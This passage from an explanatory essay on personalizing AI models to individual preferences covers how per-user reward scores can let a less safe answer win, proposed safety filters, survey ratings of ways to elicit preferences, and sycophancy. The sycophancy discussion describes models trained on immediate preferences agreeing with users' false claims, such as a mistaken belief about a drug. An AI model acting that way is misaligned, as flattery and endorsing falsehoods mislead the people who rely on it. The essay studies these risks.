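| Two lines, with the maximum dose | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

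The safer answer wins at first. But a person's scores are larger when they choose more consistently, so if Ruth became more consistent, her scores could triple and the less safe answer would win, even though what she cares about hadn't changed. Cai and colleagues suggest limiting how far personal scores can move during training, or using a shared safety model to filter out unsafe answers. A filter removes the one-line answer however much Ruth likes it, but it needs a cut-off that means the same thing for every prompt. Comparisons alone can't supply one, so developers would have to collect direct judgements of whether each answer is acceptable.

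Sycophancy is a harder case because the person it may harm is the one who chose it. Kirk and colleagues worry that models trained on immediate preferences could lead people to expect agreement, become emotionally dependent and encounter fewer views that differ from their own. But an adult who repeatedly chooses a warm, friendly chatbot has given some evidence of what they want, and a developer needs a better reason than disapproval to override that choice. Developers could perhaps let a user's preferences determine how warm the model is, but not whether it agrees with false claims.

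The PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of active methods of learning their preferences, such as asking people to state their wishes or judge answers, at 74 out of 100 on average. Methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits averaged 52. Asking people to state their wishes also lets them say which behaviours should adapt, which a few choices between answers may not reveal. If Lena picks a warm answer that also endorses her mistaken belief about a drug, she could be choosing it for the warmth or for the endorsement. Developers can avoid that ambiguity by showing her two answers that correct the mistake, one warmly and one bluntly.
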